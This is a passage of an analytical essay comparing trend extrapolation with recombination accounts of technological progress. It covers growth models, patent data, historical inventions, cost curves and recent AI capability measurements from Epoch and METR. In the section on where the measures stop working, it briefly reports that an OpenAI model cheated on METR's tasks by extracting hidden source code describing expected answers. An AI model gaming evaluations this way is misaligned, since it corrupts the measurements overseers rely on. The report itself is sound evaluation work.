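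Weitzman's model doesn't rule out a singularity. Steady growth requires that the viable share of combinations stay constant over the long run, and nobody has shown that it does. Growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine as they get more complicated, but the model can still reach infinity if combining them becomes easier. In a later model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, researchers gradually lose the ability to search all the possibilities, and progress slows without ever stopping.

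Recombination leads to a singularity in Weitzman's model only if the capacity to test ideas keeps up with the supply of them. Historically, that capacity has consisted of people and money. AI that does research might change who does the testing and what it costs, but that change would not result from recombination.

### Jones's search for the best recipe

Weitzman's example divides ideas into those that work and those that don't. But the electric light bulb mattered because it was better than a candle, not because it added another source of light. Jones (2023) therefore asks how good the best combination is instead of how many combinations work.

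He compares ideas to recipes and parts to ingredients. Ten ingredients allow 2^10, or 1,024, recipes, and twenty allow 1,048,576, about a thousand times as many. Suppose the quality of each recipe is an independent random draw, and people use only the best one they find.

A thousandfold increase in recipes, from 1,024 to 1,048,576, less than doubles the expected quality of the best one if quality follows an exponential or a normal distribution. With an exponential distribution whose average is 1, the best recipe's expected quality rises from about 7.5 to about 14.4. With a normal distribution, or bell curve, it rises from about 3.2 to about 4.9 standard deviations above the average.

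Records become harder to break as more recipes are tried. After K independent draws, the chance that the next one beats all the others is about 1 in K, whatever the distribution. In a distribution with thin tails, such as the normal, very good recipes are so rare that each new record tends to be only slightly better than the last. This growing difficulty roughly offsets the explosion in the number of recipes.

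How closely they offset each other depends on the distribution. In the table below, the number of ingredients grows at a constant percentage rate g.

| Distribution of recipe quality | Growth in the quality of the best recipe |
|---|---|
| Gompertz (extremely thin tail) | Constant amounts, so the percentage rate falls |
| Normal | Constant rate of g/2 |
| Exponential | Constant rate of g |
| Lognormal (the logarithm of quality is normal) | Percentage rate keeps rising |
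| Pareto (thick tail) | Percentage rate keeps rising |

The lognormal result makes it harder to use Jones's model as an argument against a singularity. Lognormal distributions are common in economics, and one technology could plausibly improve on another by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. With a lognormal distribution, growth in the model accelerates without limit, but it stays finite at every date because the number of ingredients grows only exponentially.

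Jones derives that exponential growth from a growing population of researchers, not from recombination. His equation is dN/dt = αR^λN^φ, where N is the number of ingredients that researchers have evaluated, R is the number of researchers, and α, λ and φ are constants. The exponent φ measures how much past discoveries help with new ones, and Jones assumes it is below 1. For example, if λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year.

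If the number of researchers stops growing, the percentage growth of ingredients gradually falls towards zero, and growth in the quality of the best recipe slows with it in the normal and exponential cases. If φ were above 1, a constant number of researchers would be enough to make N infinite at a finite date. Jones's paper is therefore good evidence that an explosion of combinations need not cause an explosion of progress, but it can't show that an explosion of progress is impossible, because its assumption about φ excludes one.

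Jones and Weitzman also disagree about the cost of searching. In Jones's model, researchers have to evaluate every recipe their ingredients allow, and the number of recipes grows much faster than any budget could. If the quality of technologies is normally distributed, beating an average one takes about two tries, beating one that is a standard deviation better takes about six, and beating one that is five standard deviations better takes more than three million. If every try cost the same, progress would slow down.

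Jones replies that only good ideas take long to evaluate, since people can reject a bad one like chicken ice cream without cooking it. He compares researchers to chess grandmasters, who quickly find good moves among an enormous number of possible lines of play. The comparison is only partly convincing, because chess has fixed rules and players learn from thousands of finished games, whereas people who work with a new component have no such record. Jones himself mentions that research teams have grown and that patents combine more technologies than they used to, which may mean that good recipes now take more people to evaluate.

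In his model, productivity grows by constant amounts instead of constant percentages if the number of recipes that researchers evaluate grows only exponentially and recipe quality follows an exponential distribution. Philippon found this pattern in the productivity data. The match doesn't prove that this mechanism caused the pattern, but the model shows that recombination with limited testing could produce growth even slower than exponential.

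### Two fits to American patents

American patents are the longest detailed record of new combinations, and researchers have fitted both kinds of curve to them.

In an earlier draft of their paper, Solé and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to the total number of patents in recent decades. They chose the singularity date that fitted best, 2027. The fitted total is proportional to 1/(2027 − t)^0.87, where t is the calendar year. The exponent is close to the value expected if any two inventions could combine.

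Bellina and colleagues, using data from 1800 to 2020, found that an exponential curve fits the growth in patents since 1900. They explain this by treating each patent as a combination of the technology codes that examiners assign to it. The number of patents rises exponentially with the number of codes, which grew only linearly until 1980, so patents grew exponentially over time. In this model, inventors constantly recombine technologies but never reach a singularity, because a new patent doesn't become a component for later inventions.

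Both the assumption and the data behind this explanation are doubtful. The history of radio includes a series of inventions that each became a component of the next. Youn and colleagues used the same kind of codes and found that new codes appeared more and more slowly, which fits poorly with linear growth until 1980. The exponential curve may still describe the patent record well even if codes don't explain it.

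The draft's forecast has larger problems. It gives two different starting years for the fitted data, 1950 and 1980, and two different exponents for recent growth, 1.5 and 2. It also divides the patent record into three periods: exponential growth during the industrial revolution, slower than exponential growth for most of the twentieth century, and hyperbolic growth only at the end. If the pattern had already changed twice, there was little reason to expect the latest one to last until 2027. The published paper omits the forecast and says that its aim was to understand when singularities might occur more than to fit data.

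The forecast had also gone wrong by 2019. The fitted curve predicts about 22 times as many new patents in 2019 as in 1985. According to Jones, American inventors alone received about 40,000 patents in 1985, and inventors from all countries received 390,000 American patents in 2019. The yearly total therefore rose less than tenfold.

Jones's figures may also explain why the two fits disagree. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019. A curve fitted only to the last few decades starts near the end of the flat stretch and shows a sharp acceleration. An exponential curve fitted from 1900 averages the flat stretch and the rise. Neither describes the whole record very well. Changes in patent law may account for part of the rise, in which case some of the acceleration was not technological.

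The choice of years affects other singularity dates too. Bellina and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population from 1000 to 2020 and got a singularity in about 2084, whereas von Foerster had put it in 2026.

Jones also looked at "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. The yearly number of these rose fourfold between 1900 and 1980, and more than twentyfold over the whole century. He takes this as support for thin tails, in which each improvement is small and steady growth requires more and more of them. In an older model by the economist Samuel Kortum, each new idea improves productivity by a constant percentage on average. Under that model, the rise in American patents would have made the economy grow about eight times as fast, but growth did not increase by anything close to that. The number of inventions could therefore grow explosively,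 as the simplest models of recombination predict, without progress doing the same.

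## Which historical observations tell the two accounts apart?

The two accounts predict different things about the historical record, although the predictions overlap in places.

| | Trend-extrapolation account | Bricolage account |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Performance stays close to its past curve | Performance may jump when a missing component arrives |
| Timing | A technology arrives when the curve reaches the level it needs | A technology arrives some time after its last component |
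| A missing component | Little delay, because people find a substitute | Delay until somebody makes that component |
| What people can forecast | Dates | Which technologies are within reach, and dates only if someone knows what is missing |

Most of the people who collected the evidence weren't comparing these two accounts, so some of it fits both.

### Simultaneous inventions

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray reached the patent office. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist, whoever the inventor is, but that nobody can know this in advance. For example, at least six men claimed to have thought independently of using electricity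 on railways, and Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly, 2010).

Simultaneous invention fits both accounts, so it doesn't help us choose between them. On the bricolage account, when the last missing part becomes available, everyone working on the problem can get it at about the same time. On the trend-extrapolation account, progress follows a curve that doesn't depend on any one person, so several people should be close to each invention when it is made. Simultaneous invention is evidence against a different view, that technology depends on a few irreplaceable geniuses.

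A list of examples also can't show how common simultaneous invention is. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) looked for independent attempts at about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970. It found them for 105, and in 72 cases more than one attempt succeeded or nearly did. Stainless steel had seven independent discoverers in four countries.

In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy found far lower rates for ordinary research. About 2–3% of scientific papers report a discovery that another paper made independently. For American patents, he counted 1,329 official disputes over who invented something first, compared with about 6.3 million patents. Even if every dispute involved simultaneous invention, the rate would be 0.02%.

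Both writers attribute the difference to importance, since a problem that looks important attracts more people. Clancy shows that if the chance of someone else publishing an idea is 2–3% a year, probably nobody will do so within twenty years. At 10% a year, the chance that nobody will falls to 12%. He concludes that the main lines of technology would probably survive the loss of any one inventor, but most of the details would not.

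The transistor is more useful for separating the two accounts, because the idea came before the means of making it. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a similar device in 1926, but Potter thinks the materials of the time almost certainly made a working one impossible. Bell Labs demonstrated the transistor about twenty years later. That delay fits the bricolage account. But computing kept getting cheaper over those years, as the trend-extrapolation account predicts, because engineers could improve relays and vacuum tubes instead.

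### Inventions that came late

If the date of an invention depended only on its parts, the invention should appear soon after the last part does. In a later project, Potter used the AI model Claude to assess whether many inventions could have come earlier. According to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), most could not have come much earlier. The aeroplane needed an engine powerful for its weight, which engineers had by about 1880. Powered flight was therefore feasible in the late 1880s at the earliest, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

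This is evidence for the bricolage account, but the method probably understates how long inventions were delayed after they became possible. Finding one part that was missing until shortly before an invention is enough to classify it as on time, while showing that it came late requires checking that every part, material and manufacturing process was available well before, as The Roots of Progress points out. A language model trained on a great deal of history can usually suggest some missing part.

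Even so, the project found clear exceptions. The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late, and canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns automatically, came quite late. A simple stethoscope is a hollow tube, which people could have made thousands of years before a French doctor did in 1816.

The bicycle is a harder case. In the 1810s, Karl von Drais built a wooden two-wheeler that the rider pushed along with his feet. According to IEEE Spectrum's *It Took the Bicycle 200 Years to Find Its Way in the World*, he covered nearly 16 kilometres in little more than an hour, faster than a typical horse-drawn carriage. Pedals came only in the 1860s. Crawford (2019) lists the technology that improved in the meantime, including cheaper steel, hollow metal tubes, wire-spoked wheels and vulcanised rubber. These made a good bicycle possible, but Crawford argues that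 nobody needed them for a first attempt. A builder could have used a wooden frame, with a belt instead of a chain and treadles instead of pedals.

Existing technologies alone aren't enough to produce an invention. Crawford (2022) argues that an invention must be technically possible and have a market. Robert Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are focused on the problem. Wind power after the 1973 oil embargo fits that description.

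These extra conditions make the bricolage account more realistic but harder to refute. Its supporters can explain a prompt invention by the recent arrival of its last part, and a fifty-year delay by the fact that nobody was looking for the invention. The account then rules out only an invention that arrives before its parts. It can give a rough date only if the usual delay is short, so Potter's result matters despite its weaknesses. A typical delay of ten or twenty years would be short enough to be useful for planning, at least for anyone who could identify the last part.

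Identifying that part can be difficult when it comes from another field. Einstein described stimulated emission, the effect behind the laser, in 1917. According to Science News' *Inventing the Light Fantastic*, nobody used it until the 1950s, when physicists built the maser, the microwave equivalent of the laser. The Second World War had helped them a great deal, because the armed forces had developed radar at shorter and shorter wavelengths and had surplus microwave equipment to give away. A forecaster who studied progress in lamps and lenses would have had no reason to predict that this would happen in the 1950s.

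### Sudden jumps in performance

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looks for jumps in 38 measures of technology, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It expresses the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year, then rose from 600 to 800 in five years. That gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the jump is 95 years.

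The researchers counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. They also judged whether each jump was a clear break from the earlier trend. They found 88 jumps, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and clear, and these came from ten events.

| Event | Measure | Size of jump (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
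| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
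| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing with a weapon | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor, 1987 | Working temperature | 140 |

The atomic bomb and the superconductor fit the bricolage account as Arthur amended it, because both depended on newly discovered phenomena. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) estimates that explosives had improved from about half the power of TNT to twice its power over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which a forecaster could not have predicted by fitting a curve to chemical explosives.

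Steady improvement in aeroplanes' speed and range, by contrast, explains why transatlantic flight cut crossing times so suddenly. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liner averaged in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. By the time an aeroplane had the range to cross, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner.

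The missile's case is similar. A missile that coasts across an ocean has to travel extremely fast to get that far, so the first one to make the distance was bound to set a speed record. Grace points out that people could have predicted this jump from the improvement in rockets. They needed to follow the curve for rockets, though, because aeroplanes still held the record for crossing the Atlantic. The most useful way of combining the two accounts in the collection is to use a list of parts to choose which curve to follow, then use that curve to estimate an approximate date.

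Some of the jumps have little to do with either account. The Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from about 75 miles away, was inaccurate and fired small shells. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time and that nobody had wanted one until the German army decided to frighten Parisians. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it apparently because he thought it was a good idea.

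The *Great Eastern* also shows how much the size of a jump depends on the curve used to extrapolate past growth. The ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing hyperbolically, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The same curve reached infinite ship size by the late 1860s, yet nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

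The collection can't show how common jumps are in technology as a whole, because the researchers chose measures they thought likely to contain jumps. Even so, 18 of the 38 measures had no jump of ten years or more, which is good evidence for the trend-extrapolation account. Particle accelerators improved steadily, as did the capacity of transatlantic cables.

A trend can stay smooth even when an important new component appears. Penicillin was a completely new kind of drug, but it didn't cause American deaths from syphilis to suddenly fall faster. The fastest fall began slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely, and an earlier drug was already fairly effective. Penicillin's main advantage seems to have been that it was much less unpleasant to take.

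Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 measures had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 material and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. Anyone who treated the jump as a single exception and went back to the old rate would have greatly underestimated later records. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but these changes in rate are a more serious problem for extrapolation than the jumps themselves.

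Jumps were most common in individual features of products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. The 16 measures of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Perhaps engineers can always push one feature to an extreme if they are willing to sacrifice others. A measure that depends on many parts might also be smoother, because a sudden improvement in one part would affect the total less. The evidence for this is weak, however, since the eight measures of basic physics weren't especially prone to jumps.

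### How well do cost curves predict?

Researchers have tested two simple rules for forecasting the cost of a technology. Under a generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested these rules and several others on 62 technologies. They gave each rule the early years of a cost record and compared its forecasts with the later costs. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their finding that Wright's law predicted best, with Moore's law not far behind. The researchers measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so a forecast of twice the true cost counted as much as a forecast of half. The square root of this error typically grew linearly, by 2.5 percentage points for each additional year, so a forecast twenty years ahead would have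 about four times the logarithmic error of one ten years ahead.

A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that Wright's law was only slightly better, and that forecasts from the two rules were usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. This makes sense because if production grows exponentially, it doubles at regular intervals, so both rules give the same curve. A forecast from one rule therefore does little to confirm a forecast from the other.

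Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled costs as a random walk with drift, which means that cost falls at a steady average rate but a random shock moves it up or down each year. They used data on 53 technologies. In such a model, a forecast goes wrong for two reasons. The shocks add up, and the forecaster has only estimated the average rate. If we ignore any connection between one year's shock and the next, the typical logarithmic error is

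K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years of past data. The shocks contribute τ, and the mistake about the average rate contributes τ²/m, which dominates in long forecasts.

Suppose a product's cost has fallen by about 9.5% a year for twenty years, with typical shocks of about 10%. The best forecast is that in another twenty years it will cost 14% of what it costs now, with a typical range of 7% to 25%. The forecast date for reaching that cost could easily be six years too early or too late. With only five years of past data, the typical error in the date would be about ten years.

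In one test in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, researchers fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014, and the actual numbers up to 2018 fell within the predicted range. In another, they compared expert estimates and cost curves for six energy technologies. Every method tended to predict slower cost reductions than people achieved, so extending a curve can underestimate progress.

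This is the best evidence for the trend-extrapolation account, but it covers only products that already exist. The tests require years of recorded prices, so they leave out ideas that never worked. A price curve for vacuum tubes would not have helped predict the transistor. When a new technology needs something to become cheap enough, a cost curve can give a useful estimate of when that will happen, but there are no prices to extrapolate if nobody has made that thing yet.

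### A smooth curve from trial and error

Tinkering with parts can produce curves this regular, so their regularity is compatible with the bricolage account. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney et al., 2009) shows this with a model that treats a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. Because the components have to fit together, changing one means changing some of the others. The model repeats the following steps.

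1. Pick a component at random.
2. Give that component, and every component that has to change with it, a new cost at random.
3. Keep the changes if the total cost of the group falls.
4. Otherwise, restore the old versions.

If each group contains d components, the cost of the whole technology falls in proportion to 1/n^(1/(dγ)), where n is the number of attempts so far and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. This can be derived roughly by writing C for the present cost as a fraction of the highest possible cost. A new component is cheap enough with probability proportional to C^γ, so all d new components are cheap enough with probability proportional to C^(dγ). Each success reduces the cost by an amount proportional to C. The cost therefore falls at a rate proportional to C^(1 + dγ) per attempt, which gives the formula.

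Progress gets harder as the technology improves, and much harder if its parts depend on one another. When γ = 1, halving the cost requires the total number of attempts to grow twofold if components can change independently, eightfold if every change involves three components, and 1,024-fold if every change involves ten.

These simulated inventors have no plan and know nothing about the curve, yet on average the cost follows it. A regular trend is therefore no reason to reject the bricolage account. The model can also produce long pauses followed by sudden improvements if some components are connected to many more parts than others and become bottlenecks.

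The model by McNerney and colleagues can make each component cheaper, but it can't add a new kind of component, such as a transistor to replace a vacuum tube. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) compares it with Arthur and Polak's simulation, in which new circuits did appear but performance wasn't tracked over time, and notes that both leave out the exchange between science and technology. Progress came in bursts in Arthur and Polak's simulation, while McNerney and colleagues mostly got smooth curves. Together, the two models suggest that improving an existing design is much more predictable than producing a new one, and the historical tests show the same pattern.

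In the formula, cost depends on the number of attempts, not on the number of years. If inventors make the same number of attempts every year, the annual percentage improvement shrinks. With d = 3 and γ = 1, cost falls by about 3.3% a year after ten years of work and by less than 0.7% a year after fifty. The percentage stays constant only if the number of attempts grows exponentially.

### The growing effort behind Moore's law

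Research on computer chips has followed that pattern. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated research productivity by dividing the rate of improvement by the number of researchers. Moore's law held, but by the 2010s keeping it going took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, they found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, the number of researchers has to grow by about 5.5% a year to keep economic growth constant.

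The number of researchers and the rate of improvement are both hard to measure. Bloom and his co-authors estimated the number of researchers from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. For chips, they had to decide which companies' spending to count, since some of the progress comes from equipment suppliers. Chip makers also pay people to reduce power use or design new products. These problems could change the figure of 18 considerably, but only very large errors would remove the increase.

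The choice of unit matters more. Bloom and his co-authors measured growth in percentages, so a doubling from two thousand transistors to four thousand counted the same as a doubling from two billion to four billion. If they had counted the transistors added to each chip, they would have found an enormous rise in research productivity. Percentages seem the better choice for testing Moore's law, since the law is about doublings.

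The case for measuring growth in percentages is weaker for the economy as a whole, because productivity may grow by a constant amount each year, as Philippon found. If it does, percentage growth falls even when research adds as much each year as before, and some of the decline that Bloom and his co-authors measured comes from their use of percentages. That doesn't explain the whole decline, because many more researchers are now producing the same constant amount.

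A forecaster who extends Moore's law therefore also assumes that research effort will keep growing, usually without saying so. This matters beyond chips because Kurzweil used the law as a template for technological progress in general, as Fisher and Severini note.

An eighteenfold increase in research effort over about forty years is growth of roughly 7% a year. For a rough calculation, suppose that chips follow a formula like McNerney's, with total research effort in place of the number of attempts. If yearly effort keeps growing at 7%, the next ten doublings take 20 years. If it stays at its present level, they take about 43 years, because each doubling needs about 15% more work than the last. The tenth doubling would then come more than two decades later, even without a physical limit or a missing component.

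## Has AI advanced along a trend or by new combinations of parts?

Researchers have measured AI language models closely since 2023, and the history of the models' main parts is well documented. That makes AI a good case for comparing the two accounts, although the record is short.

### Two measures of progress

A test of AI stops being useful once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, avoids this problem by combining many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models score more for passing hard tests than easy ones, so Epoch can compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scores 150.

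METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete unit, the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task at which an AI system is expected to succeed half the time. METR estimates it in four steps.

1. It times people with the relevant skills on a set of tasks, mostly in software.
2. It has AI systems attempt the same tasks.
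3. It fits a curve that relates a system's chance of success to the time people needed.
4. It reads off the task length at which that chance is 50%.

| Model | Released | ECI score | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 5.3 hours |
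| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | About 12 hours |

The first four horizons come from a table that METR (2026) published in January. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

A five-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can be trusted with five hours of work. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR's original estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. As Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains, both numbers come from the same curve. If that curve has the usual logistic form, the chance of success is

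1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.5 give a k of about 0.58, and the horizon for 90% success is then about seven minutes.

The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb that every five ECI points double the 80% time horizon. Linear growth on the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in task length. For example, a model line that gains 14 points a year would double its horizon about every four months.

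### The break in 2024

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its developers train it to find steps that lead to correct answers. Epoch fits one line to the record-setting models that reason and another to the record-setting models that don't. The record rose by about 6 points a year for models without reasoning and by 14 points a year for reasoning models.

The two largest steps in Epoch's list of records came with the first reasoning models. The record had risen by less than 4 points in the fifteen months before June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130. On 12 September, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 and its o1-preview scored 135.8. In December, o1 reached 142.7. No later record in the list, which runs to August 2026, beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points.

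A forecast based on the old trend would have been much too low. Extended to June 2026, the line for models without reasoning reaches about 144, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, a difference of almost three years of progress at the old rate. Progress also stayed fast after the jump, as it often did in Grace's collection of earlier technologies.

The date of the break depends on the method. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration, from about 8 to 15 points a year, to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. It dated a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The April date may come from fitting a line that can bend but can't jump, because such a line has to steepen before the jump to reach the scores that follow it.

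Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, including a hyperbolic one. The researchers fitted each curve to the early scores, measured its errors on later ones, then added one more score and repeated. They judged the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months.

On three of the four measures tested (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and an index of mathematics tests), the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models jumped ahead and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the test doesn't rule out hyperbolic growth, but the data can be explained without it.

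The fourth measure, a set of programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such conditions, but notes that it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML scores, which may be too little to detect a change in the trend.

Growth in METR's horizons sped up too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In its January 2026 table, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, and an 89-day one by 17. More recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months, or eightfold growth a year.

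### Has progress sped up again?

The public record can't settle whether there was a second acceleration, because the answer depends on which of two neighbouring models we use to divide the period. The record ECI score rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, released in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. But if we divide the period at GPT-5 Pro, released two months after GPT-5, the rates are 12.8 before and 18.2 after.

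Epoch's line did well in its first real test. For almost three months after June 2026, no model in the list beat Claude Fable 5, and by the end of August the line was 2.5 points above the record. Then OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Epoch gave it 167, compared with the line's prediction of 165.3 for that date and 90% range of 162 to 171. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

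There is stronger evidence of a second acceleration inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Its main result is that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused most of the current acceleration.

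Some of the difference may come from the choice of company and period. Anthropic's best model was 3 ECI points behind the record at the end of September 2025 and held the record the following June, so part of its progress was catching up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

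### Which forecasts came closest?

In February 2025, someone extending METR's seven-month doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon would have forecast a horizon of about 3 hours for February 2026. The actual figure was about 12 hours, which that trend would not have reached until about March 2027. A four-month doubling time would have given 7 hours and an 89-day one 15 hours, but METR published the 89-day figure only near the end of the forecast period.

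Forecasters who expected the doubling time to keep shrinking made the opposite mistake. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, projected faster-than-exponential growth that reached four hours at 80% success by the end of that year. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong discussion, one commenter pointed out that GPT-5 managed only 25 minutes and doubted that any model would do eight times better by December. The commenter was right, since Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes in November.

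But Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at four hours. So the forecast was off by a factor of nine at the end of 2025, but AI reached the forecast level only a few months late. Part of that rapid rise may come from METR's switch to a new set of tasks in January.

People who relied on judgement seem to have been too cautious. By thezvi's account, METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that AI was improving faster than he had realised. These are only a few people, and those who predicted correctly had less reason to write about it. On this limited evidence, extending a recent trend worked better than expert judgement, but extending a long-term trend missed the most important change.

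### Where the measures stop working

METR has been running out of difficult tasks for its measurements. Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its January task set. That set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous set. Switching to it also raised GPT-5's measured horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3.6 hours, although the model was the same.

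Models can also cheat on these tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and scored such attempts. A better model may also be better at cheating, which could affect the trend.

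Naam compares the tests with data from AI companies about their own work. At 80% success, he estimates a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on ECI scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because its human times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert in a particular area works much faster.

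Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the test trends predicted. This is a bigger problem for trend extrapolation than the gap itself, since a constant gap would only delay the date. But employees may give better models harder and vaguer tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. METR gives each model the same tasks, which makes its results easier to compare over time, but those tasks are less like real work.

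### The parts of a language model

Almost every leading language model uses the transformer, a design published in 2017 whose main parts already existed.

| Part | What it does | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Finds which other words matter for interpreting a word | Machine translation, 2014 |
| Residual connections | Add each layer's input to its output, so that engineers can train deeper networks | Image recognition, 2015 |
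| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range | Networks that read words in sequence, 2016 |

Attention does most of the work of combining information from different words. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query q, a key k and a value v. To update one word, it compares that word's query with the key of every word j, including its own, and gets the score

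s_j = (q · k_j)/√d

where d is the length of the lists. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by dividing each e^(s_j) by the sum of them all, and uses these weights to average the values. If there are only two words, with scores of 2 and 0, the first gets 88% of the weight and the second 12%. A residual connection adds the result to the word's original numbers, and layer normalisation rescales the total.

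The researchers also added new details, such as running several attention calculations side by side. But their most important step was removing the network that earlier translation systems had used alongside attention to process words one after another. Without that network, a computer could process every word of a training text at the same time, which suited the graphics chips already in use for AI.

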